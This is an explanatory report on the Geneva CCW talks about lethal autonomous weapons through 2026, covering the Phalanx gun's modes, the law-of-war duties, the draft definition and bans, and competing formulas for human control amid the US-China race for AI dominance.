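# Human control of autonomous weapons in international diplomacy, and efforts to restrain the competition for AI dominance

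## Autonomous weapons and the forums that discuss them

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by its operator. UN documents use the name "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, and campaigners say "killer robots". Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional arms. They mainly disagree about control requirements, which are rules on what people must know, decide, limit or be able to stop when they use such a weapon.

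The talks have continued while the United States and China compete for the lead in military AI. Leaders of the two countries have also discussed human control of the technology since 2024. This raises two questions. The first is what control states have demanded over autonomous weapons and how much of it they have been willing to put in writing. The second is why the competition makes that control harder to secure and endangers peace even when every weapon does what its operator intended.

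### One gun, three ways of running it

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Writing for the US Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) explains that the gun is used when a threat is seconds from impact, and that it responds automatically because people react too slowly. The radar searches, a computer evaluates and tracks what the radar finds, the gun fires, and the computer checks whether the target is gone. The manufacturer, General Dynamics, advertises the whole sequence as "completely autonomous" in *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024).

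The crew can choose between two modes from a control panel. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, then waits for the operator to fire. In automatic mode, the same computer picks the threat, opens fire and assesses the result without human action. Both modes use the same barrel, radar and ammunition and differ only in a software setting, so someone looking at the gun from the quayside could not tell which mode the crew had chosen.

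Military writers describe these arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and firing on targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the Defense Department's definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Phalanx in manual mode comes close to this, though the computer proposes the target and the operator only approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it, as when Phalanx runs in automatic mode with a sailor at the panel. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation, as when Phalanx runs in automatic mode with no sailor there.

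The sailor's supervision may not help much. At its higher firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, Phalanx would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds of continuous fire. If the sailor took ten seconds to doubt the computer's choice, about half the rounds would already be gone.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, counts weapons as autonomous whether or not a person supervises their operation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classifies them by how they apply force. Once activated, the weapon strikes when sensor readings match a stored "target profile", such as a shape, a radar signature or a speed, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Landmines fit this description, and most of them contain no computer. The UN's disarmament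 office (UNODA) points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon can be autonomous without AI. A guided missile that steers itself to a target a person has picked is not autonomous in this sense, and neither is a drone that merely flies itself. Loitering munitions, which are drones with a built-in warhead that circle an area until a target turns up, are autonomous if an onboard sensor finds the target, but not if an operator does.

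Weapons that can switch between manual and automatic modes are difficult to write rules for. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks stated for the record that the states' working definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode would seem to meet the definition even while its crew keeps it in manual.

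### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, as the parties to the Geneva talks reaffirmed in 2019. Most of the debate concerns three of its duties.

The first is distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at fighters and military objects. They must also spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Phalanx has little difficulty meeting this duty when it fires at missiles over open water, because anti-ship missiles are military objects. But the current version can also engage helicopters and small fast boats, and a small fast boat may carry attackers or civilians. The ICRC draws the same contrast on land. A tank is always a military object, whereas a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed produces sensor readings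 much like those of a truck in which civilians are fleeing. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to raise one to fire may produce similar sensor readings.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if those launching it expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The US Navy has adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets and mortar shells. If such a gun guards a base inside a city, rounds that miss may come down on the streets, and the commander has to judge whether protecting the base justifies the danger. The commander could decide differently for a full barracks than for an empty storage shed. The rule applies even though the gun is defensive, because treaty law counts violence against the adversary as an attack "whether in offence or in defence".

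Precautions are the feasible steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. They include checking the target, choosing a less dangerous weapon or moment, and calling off the attack if the facts change. For the gun in the city, that might mean blocking fire in the direction of a hospital, loading ammunition that bursts in the air, and keeping someone at the panel who can cancel the attack if an airliner strays into range.

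All of these duties fall on people, but lawyers disagree on whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it or when it selects a target. They also disagree on whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five. The ICRC holds that each engagement of a separate target is a separate attack, and that each begins at activation, since that is the last moment at which a person can make the legal judgement. On this view, a commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it runs. The ICRC believes nobody can do that without tight limits on targets, place and duration, and it wants a new treaty to set those limits.

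In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification and engagement can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Both positions have merit, but for different targets. The accuracy argument is strongest for the missile at sea, where a match with the stored profile more or less settles the legal question, and weakest for the surrendering soldier, whom the weapon should not fire at however accurate it is.

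### Geneva and New York

States have debated autonomous weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention itself contains general provisions. The restrictions are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Supporters of a binding rule on autonomous weapons would like to add a sixth protocol. The parties review the treaty every five years and have assigned the drafting on autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations. Any party may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups can attend.

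The CCW works by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says this gives either country a veto over any move towards binding rules. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the parties agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers. They could not agree to ban landmines, and frustrated governments left to write the Ottawa Convention elsewhere. The United States did not ratify it. The argument for consensus is that any text adopted this way has the assent of the states that build the weapons. Consensus also suits governments that want no new rules. At a September 2026 preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called the CCW the "best possible platform" for the subject and, in the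 same speech, saw no convincing argument for further restrictions.

The UN General Assembly in New York includes every UN member and decides by vote, so a handful of opponents cannot stop a resolution, whereas a single objection can in Geneva. On 6 November 2025 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Such resolutions are not binding, so the General Assembly could only call on the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

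The main dates, for the years to 2023 from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, are these:

- 2014: CCW parties hold a first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and repeat it in 2015 and 2016.
- 2016: The treaty's Fifth Review Conference creates the expert group, which first meets in November 2017.
- 2019: The parties endorse a set of guiding principles, among them that IHL continues to apply and that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons.
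- 2023: The parties instruct the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegations can thus draft the contents without first agreeing whether they will be binding.
- 4 September 2026: After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopts a report containing those elements. The session runs into the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the text "significantly watered down".
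- 21 November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference ends without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the group receives two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and the parties put off deciding on its legal form.

### The competition for AI dominance

AI dominance means a lead in AI large enough to give one state lasting military or economic superiority over its rivals. The competition for it involves much more than weapons. A government that wants such a lead needs advanced chips, data centres, electricity and researchers, and it may try to keep some of these from its rivals. The resulting technology is general-purpose. The same kind of model can write commercial software, sift intelligence reports and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks.

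Rules for autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx gun affect almost none of the competition for AI dominance, and even a complete ban on such weapons would leave most of it unchanged. Existing rules and legal analyses cover only some military uses of AI. The US directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. The ICRC's legal analysis excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions to a person who formally decides. The states meeting in Geneva have also deliberately avoided restricting the underlying technology. Their expert group concluded in 2019 that the possibility of use in weapons should not, by itself, be a reason to restrict research on autonomous technologies.

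The competition for AI dominance also affects autonomous weapons. US policy does not prohibit them, and according to the Congressional Research Service, senior defence officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. Officials in Moscow or Beijing can reason in the same way. Each government's preparations then give the others a reason to prepare, and a rule that slows a weapon down, for instance by making it wait for human input, starts to look as if it would disadvantage only the governments that obey it.

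The resolution of November 2025 listed an arms race, miscalculation, escalation, and a lower threshold for going to war among the dangers that autonomous weapons pose to peace. A lasting lead in AI as a whole would put more at stake, because a government that believed its rival was about to gain one might see a reason to act first, while it still could.

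## Which weapons the draft rules cover and what they would ban

The elements in the expert group's September 2026 report begin with paragraph 25, which describes the weapons that the rest of the elements cover. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this description a "working characterization", and states may still revise it if they ever negotiate a treaty. The bans and control requirements that follow apply only to weapons that fit this description.

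### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted wording. Under it, an autonomous weapon combines at least one weapon with technological components "operating together", and the combination as a whole must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

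The words "operating together" entered the text only in the final week. In November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the group had provisionally agreed on an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. By December 2025 the chair's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the term "functionally integrated". Mexico's delegate valued that term because the parts of a weapon need not be physically joined. For example, a launcher can be on a truck and its radar on a hill.

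In den Bosch replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together" on 31 August 2026. In the transcripts of that week's meetings, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that the new phrase has the same meaning and avoids words that delegations understood differently. Britain's delegate agreed that "functionally integrated" had no accepted definition. Israel's delegate had worried that it was too broad.

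Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same thing and thinks the new one is broader. Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The boundary is harder to find in a modern network. One sensor may spot a possible target, a program elsewhere may check it, and a distant launcher may fire. Different machines may fill each role in the next attack. Sari argues that, under the adopted wording, it may not be possible to tell in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

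Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. Under the draft rules, a surveillance drone that sometimes feeds data to an autonomous launcher might need such a review, although it carries no weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended the rules to be this broad, but does not call the breadth a flaw.

Sari also objects to the words "capable of". He writes that, read literally, they could cover a single sensor merely because it could contribute to a strike. That seems to stretch the sentence, since the combination as a whole has to be capable of all three tasks, and a camera cannot engage a target. His point about networks is stronger. The chair's explanation shows what the chair took delegations to mean, but it gives a military lawyer no test for deciding whether a particular drone belongs to a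 weapon. The old wording at least suggested asking whether the weapon would work without the drone.

Under the adopted text, a weapon is autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets itself. The November 2024 draft said "identify and/or select, and engage", which would have covered a weapon that did only one of the first two tasks before attacking. The adopted text does not cover a system that finds and labels vehicles but leaves a person to choose among them.

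Delegates argued longer over whether the definition should mention killing. Russia, South Korea and Greece wanted it in the main sentence. Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon attacked a civilian who lost a limb but lived, and Denmark's pointed out that IHL's rules on weapons contain no test of lethality. In den Bosch said he needed the words "with lethal force" to get consensus, and the group settled on "loss of life". Sub-paragraph B covers Panama's case by keeping a weapon that can kill within the definition even when a particular use only wounds someone or wrecks a building. The definition excludes weapons that cannot kill, such as an autonomous radio jammer and, it seems, an autonomous laser that could only blind people. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers would probably forbid such a laser anyway.

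The closing phrase, on intervention, covers weapons whose operators only watch. For example, a sailor who sits at the Phalanx panel and lets the gun fire in automatic mode has not intervened.

Under sub-paragraph A, a weapon still counts as autonomous when people have programmed in the kinds of target it may attack, but not when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway's delegate gave the examples of an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, nor would "enemy vehicles" in general.

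Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read a similar understanding into the record, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. On this understanding, the exception covers a formation that personnel have picked out, but not a category within which the machine chooses. Bangladesh and Panama had wanted the wording "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each target in the group. The chair declined, arguing that the word "group" would then add nothing.

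### A mine, a missile, a loitering munition and a computer program

An anti-personnel landmine kills without anyone operating it, and the soldier who buried it did not choose the victim, so the exception does not apply. Whether the mine meets the definition depends on whether a pressure plate can "identify" and "select" anything. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, but several delegations assumed that the group's definition did not cover them. China's delegate said that passively activated weapons, which have existed since the First World War, are non-autonomous, and warned against wording that would include them. Paragraph 25 can be read either way. The question hardly matters for simple mines, because the CCW has a separate protocol on them. A mine that used a camera and image-recognition software to wait for a certain type of vehicle would seem to meet every part of the definition.

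A homing missile is easier to classify. The definition covers it if a pilot fires it into a valley to attack any tank it finds there, but not if the pilot locks it onto one tank, however sophisticated its steering, because a person has then determined the specific target.

Loitering munitions complicate the exception because hours can pass between the choice of a target and the strike. An operator might designate a particular truck, for example, and the munition might circle for three hours before hitting it. The exception seems to apply because the operator chose the target, but the truck may have changed hands in the meantime. Ireland's delegate called the exception a loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment degrades the longer a weapon runs. Brazil wanted to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. In den Bosch tried adding "and the moment of engagement", but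 Singapore objected that nobody can fix that moment in advance even for ordinary missiles and torpedoes. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Belgium feared that any such phrase would let armed forces take a weapon out of the definition by setting its target and timing beforehand. The understanding that the chair finally read out covered who had chosen the targets but not how long before the strike they had been chosen.

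The main sentence and the exception are also in tension, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what people do with it in a given attack. A munition with two modes could therefore be an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on the next. The same may be true of Phalanx, since the exception could apply whenever the crew runs it in manual mode. Rules on use can allow for this variation, but duties that apply before anyone uses the weapon, such as testing, fit less well because the engineers who build it cannot know which missions it will be used for.

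A decision-support system that ranks buildings as possible targets and shows the list to an officer falls outside paragraph 25 as long as the officer decides, because the system engages nothing itself and a person determines each target. The definition sets no standard for how carefully the officer must decide, so the system stays outside the rules even if the officer accepts every suggestion within seconds. It is less certain whether the rules cover a program that passes its suggestions straight to an autonomous weapon. Australia's delegate said that states did not aim to capture decision-support systems that supply such a weapon with information, but on Sari's reading of "operating together" the program could be part of the weapon.

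Some governments worried that the definition was too broad. Czechia's delegate did not want it to include air and missile defences, which have to react within seconds. But meeting the definition in paragraph 25 does not make a weapon illegal. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records many delegations making this point in 2025, when they argued for a broad definition and left the question of bans to a later part of the text. France's delegate noted that IHL still applies to weapons outside the definition.

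### China's narrower account

China wanted the definition to depend on a system's purpose. On 31 August its delegate proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". He argued that the chair's text would classify an autonomous device for marking or lighting up battlefield targets as a lethal autonomous weapon, because in extreme circumstances it might hit and kill someone.

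In den Bosch answered with the example of the 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was designed to shoot at aircraft but turned out to be an excellent anti-tank weapon. Armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, and outsiders cannot easily establish what the designers intended. Another problem was that most weapons an army would want to make autonomous are officially meant for use against equipment. China's wording would have excluded from the rules a drone that hunts radars, a missile that searches for tanks and the Phalanx gun, because all three are meant primarily to destroy objects, though the drone and the missile will often kill the crews. India had also suggested the words "designed to", but the group adopted neither proposal.

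China's definition of the weapons states should ban is narrower still. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it listed five traits of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions or targets, and learns in ways that take its abilities beyond what people expect. China regarded highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with IHL.

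If the ban applies only to weapons with all five traits, a working stop button is enough to exempt a weapon. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked indiscriminately, so China could support such a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build. The ban would still rule out some very dangerous designs before anyone tried them. But it would allow a munition that spent a day searching a city for people who looked like fighters, as long as its operator could call it back.

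### What the draft would have banned

Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. Switzerland's delegate said on 3 September, in the United Nations transcript for that day, that his government would judge the text partly by whether it kept this logic. The restrictions consist mainly of requirements for human judgement and control, which the next section examines. In the draft of July 2026 the bans took up paragraphs 31 to 34. They came in the same order as in the December 2025 text, which forbade the following:

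- Paragraph 31: using autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that are otherwise incapable of complying with IHL.
- Paragraph 32: using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".
- Paragraph 33: directing autonomous weapons at civilians or civilian objects.
- Paragraph 34: making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures.

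Paragraphs 31 and 33 forbid nothing that was legal before. For example, an army already may not aim at civilians with any weapon, whether a rifle or an autonomous drone. Paragraph 32 also refers to IHL, but it comes closer to a rule about autonomy because it concerns whether the user can foresee what the weapon will do. Whether a weapon passes this test also depends on the circumstances. A munition that searches for trucks might pass if it is used for ten minutes over an empty desert, but fail if it is used for a week over a province full of refugees. The ICRC (2026) has warned that weapons which keep learning in ways their users cannot follow may be indiscriminate, and paragraph 32 seems to cover those too. However, it sets no numerical limits on time or area, so each government would decide whether its own weapons passed.

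Paragraph 34 would have gone furthest in practice, since the others concern only use. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine's delegate asked whether it was meant to work like the absolute bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction, and if not, what new standard it created. Australia could accept it if a later treaty spelled out the exceptions. The next day, in den Bosch deleted it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. The following paragraph, a general duty to use autonomous weapons only as the law allows, then became paragraph 34, so the number refers to quite different rules in the July draft and in later versions.

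Another ban had disappeared earlier. Digital Watch describes a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited using autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control. By December 2025, the text described such control only as "needed" to ensure compliance with the law. Human control had moved from the tier of bans to the tier of restrictions, and most governments could accept the remaining bans without changing their plans.

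### The ICRC's two additions

In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to keep the July draft and add two rules. The first, in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. It covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. A weapon that searches for tanks would remain legal, even though its strikes kill the crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

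The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The weapons endanger civilians and might also kill soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Once armies own such weapons, armed groups and criminals may get hold of them.

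The second rule would require "that the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars are military by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, and they can quickly stop being lawful targets. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. Someone who looked at the bus just before firing might notice the change, but a weapon that has stored the bus as a target probably will not, because the bus looks the same to its sensors.

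The December 2025 draft included a similar measure restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", though without the words "by nature". The July draft dropped it. When the chair listed his main changes on 3 September, he mentioned neither of the ICRC's additions.

Both rules would have drawbacks for some governments. Regular armies own plenty of equipment that is military by nature, while insurgents fight from pickup trucks and private houses. Under the second rule, an army could use autonomous weapons against another state's tanks but not against a truck with a machine gun bolted to its bed, if lawyers regard the truck as a civilian vehicle in military use. The ban on targeting people would also cover an automatic gun on a fenced border where no civilian ever goes. Governments that expect to fight insurgents or guard such borders have an obvious reason to refuse these rules.

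*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, supports a ban on targeting people but stresses that it would leave other serious problems unsolved. For example, a weapon that attacks buses has a vehicle as its target profile, so the first rule would not stop it, and only the second would protect the passengers.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia argue that existing IHL is sufficient, and Jurist attributes the lack of a treaty mandate in November 2026 to their opposition. Their argument has some force, because IHL already prohibits weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, as well as the careless use of lawful ones. A government that ignores those rules would probably ignore a new treaty too. New bans could also deny armies the accuracy that the US government expects from autonomous weapons.

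Other governments joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. Turkey's delegate said that the word "must" in the text, including in paragraphs 31, 32 and 34, reflected obligations that states already had, and bound each state only as far as its own treaties did. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that the references to control and human judgement created no standard beyond existing IHL.

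On the other side, Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts more than 70 governments that regard the elements as a basis for negotiations in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC is between the two camps on one point. Its delegate said on 1 September that existing rules require people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The ICRC still wants new prohibitions because it thinks autonomous weapons raise problems that those rules do not adequately address.

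Whether a new ban is needed depends on the case. Existing law seems to be enough for Phalanx firing at missiles over open sea, and a new ban would achieve nothing there.

The bus is a much harder case. Suppose a commander activates a munition at dawn to destroy a bus full of soldiers, but when it strikes at noon, the passengers are civilians. The bus is no longer a lawful target, but whether the commander broke the law depends on when the attack began, which is unsettled. If it began at activation, the decision may have been reasonable given what the commander knew then. The commander still had a duty to cancel the attack when the facts changed, but only as far as that was feasible, and it may not have been if nobody was watching the bus. If the attack began when the munition selected the bus, no person made a decision at that moment. The ICRC's second rule would avoid the question by barring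 the commander from sending an autonomous weapon after a bus at all.

A surrendering soldier raises a similar problem. Existing law forbids attacking him, but no rule expressly forbids deploying a weapon that fires at anyone who looks like a soldier. The user can argue that surrender was unlikely at that place and time, and a court would have to decide afterwards whether that was reasonable. If targeting people were banned, the user would know beforehand that deploying the weapon was illegal. The case for new law is therefore strongest for these two prohibitions, and weak for paragraphs that repeat existing IHL.

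Supporters of existing law can reply that new weapons always raise such questions, and that armies answer them through manuals, training and legal reviews. But the reviews are an unreliable safeguard. Ukraine's delegate observed that some parties to Additional Protocol I have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones. Each government also reviews its own weapons, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition.

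Delegations disagreed about which law the general duty of lawful use should refer to. Panama and Bangladesh wanted it to cover international law as a whole, including human rights law and criminal law. Israel wanted it to mention only IHL, and feared that a broader phrase would bring in obligations from other bodies of law. In den Bosch turned to the CCW's preamble, which every party had already accepted and which refers to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict.

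The deepest disagreement is over whether existing law requires a human decision. According to the ICRC, IHL presupposes human judgement. Some military lawyers reply that the rules on precautions require only that a certain analysis be done before an attack, and that a machine may one day do it as well as an officer. If they are right, a government that wants people to keep making these decisions cannot rely on existing law. If the ICRC is right, a new rule would only state an existing duty, but that duty would still have no agreed limits. No existing treaty specifies how many hours before a strike a commander may make the judgement, or how large an area a single judgement may cover.

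## What human control would require in practice

Almost every government in the Geneva talks accepts that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, including governments that want no new rules. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with international humanitarian law, then said states should choose its forms and methods. Governments disagree about which decisions people must make and whether someone must still be able to stop the weapon afterwards.

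### Three formulas and the wording that survived

Campaigners and many of the governments that want a treaty use the phrase "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derive the phrase from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who merely presses a fire button when a computer prompts, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control anything. Article 36 (2016) breaks the idea down into predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with the potential to intervene in time; and some standard of accountability.

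The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgement. The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require anyone to control it manually. In its 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within a single weapon.

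The expert group's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in den Bosch asked delegations during consultations in 2025 whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier and more indirectly. The drafts' wording allowed either answer. The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS tied such control to compliance with international law and listed measures for achieving it.

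The formulas differ on munitions that nobody can contact after launch. Suppose a commander studies an area and sends such a munition to search it for an hour. The commander's careful decision could be enough under the US formula. The December draft would also allow the launch if the munition destroyed or disabled itself when the hour was up. Article 36's list would seem to rule it out because nobody could intervene. Without the time limit and the self-destruct mechanism, only the US formula might still permit the weapon, though other parts of US policy restrict where and for how long such weapons operate.

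Of the three formulas, meaningful human control has the strictest requirements for what the operator must know and be able to do. But a fully informed commander who deliberately sends a weapon against a hospital, with a working stop button, still meets those requirements. The commander would not meet the expert group's formula, because it ties control to compliance with the law.

None of the three formulas was kept unchanged. The July 2026 draft referred to "human judgement and control", and in den Bosch proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment" on 1 September. The text still had the new order hours before the group adopted its report on 4 September, and in den Bosch described the adopted requirement in the same terms a week later.

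Reversing the word order separated "human" from "control". According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Britain's delegate welcomed this because armed forces also control weapons through technical and organisational measures. Israel's delegate thought the old order encouraged people to think continuous supervision was required. Pakistan's delegate replied that only people set a weapon's area, duration and targets, and that the new order suggested a machine could control itself. Norway regarded the original wording as already "a major concession", and was willing to consider reversing it only if the rest of the text kept the substance of human control.

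Pakistan had reason to worry, because lawyers had already made a similar argument. The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a blog post that differs from the organisation's own position, argues that people determine a weapon's behaviour by writing its software, so its operation is an exercise of human control whether or not anyone can oversee it at the time. If that is right, every autonomous weapon that works properly is under human control, and the requirement excludes only malfunctions. However, a programmer shapes what a weapon will do without knowing exactly where it will be used or who will be there.

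### Judgement and the power to act on it

A clause in the chair's version of 1 September mattered more than the order of the words before it. Under it, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the anticipated effects of the attack would comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate objected that a state could meet this condition by making the determination in good faith, whether or not it could then restrain the weapon. Norway's delegate cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. He thought a decision made before activation would be enough only in some cases.

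Ireland proposed that people must also keep the ability to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. Singapore responded that in air defence, a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the Irish wording did not demand constant direct control, only that someone be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at any moment when the law requires one.

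On that reading, a Phalanx crew could meet the requirement by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic and which directions to block, since no new legal judgement is likely to be needed in the few seconds of an engagement. Such advance choices are less likely to be enough for a munition that searches for hours, because the longer it flies, the more likely something will happen that a careful commander would want to act on.

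Israel objected to the clause for the opposite reason. Its delegate said that IHL does not require a human determination for each use and that the text should concern the legal outcome, however a state reaches it. The ICRC's delegate took a middle position, agreeing that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but holding that people must control its effects in each attack and that compliance must carry through into action. This seems the most useful test, because it can apply to a ship's gun and a long-range munition without requiring the same supervision of both. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) had considered a single standard for every weapon too restrictive, but they also rejected the view, which they associated with the Netherlands, that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Planning does little to control a weapon that pursues targets of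 opportunity, especially among civilians.

In den Bosch moved the disputed paragraphs to an informal session planned for the evening of 3 September. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that nobody should read the result as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### The four measures

Paragraph 36 of the July draft listed four kinds of measure, and the December text contained earlier versions of them. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the July measures.

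Sub-paragraph (a) placed the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses whether using it is lawful. In the December version, that assessment had to cover ethical considerations and the effects of letting the machine identify, select and engage targets. This requirement would prevent a commander from treating the software's approval as the legal decision. Israel found the mixture of command, law and ethics confusing and wanted to keep only the first sentence. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report does not mention ethical considerations.

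Sub-paragraph (b) required users to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It set no figures, so a state could comply with a time limit of ten minutes or ten days if it judged that the circumstances allowed it. The ICRC noted that the wording required only that users *can* impose such limits, and considered this the bare minimum.

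The chair left the number of engagements out of his suggestions of 1 September, though "scale of operation" arguably covers it already. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it, and the ICRC's delegate said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had made the same request. Norway explained that a weapon stays closer to its commander's intent if it needs fresh authorisation after a certain number of attacks. A limit of one engagement would also stop a munition carrier with six warheads after its first mistake, whereas a time limit might still allow it to make the same mistake six times in a minute.

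Under sub-paragraph (c) of the December text, a system could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January 2026 consultation were concerned about that qualifier. Israel wanted to prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that the revised draft used "material", which he considered more precise than terms such as "substantially". He had also split one of the measures in two, and the rule on mission parameters became sub-paragraph (d).

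Turkey understood the final version to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had already authorised. On this reading, a munition could fly around a storm by itself but could not add a new kind of vehicle to its target list. Self-protection is harder to classify, because if a munition may attack whatever appears to threaten it, its target list can grow during the mission without anyone changing a parameter.

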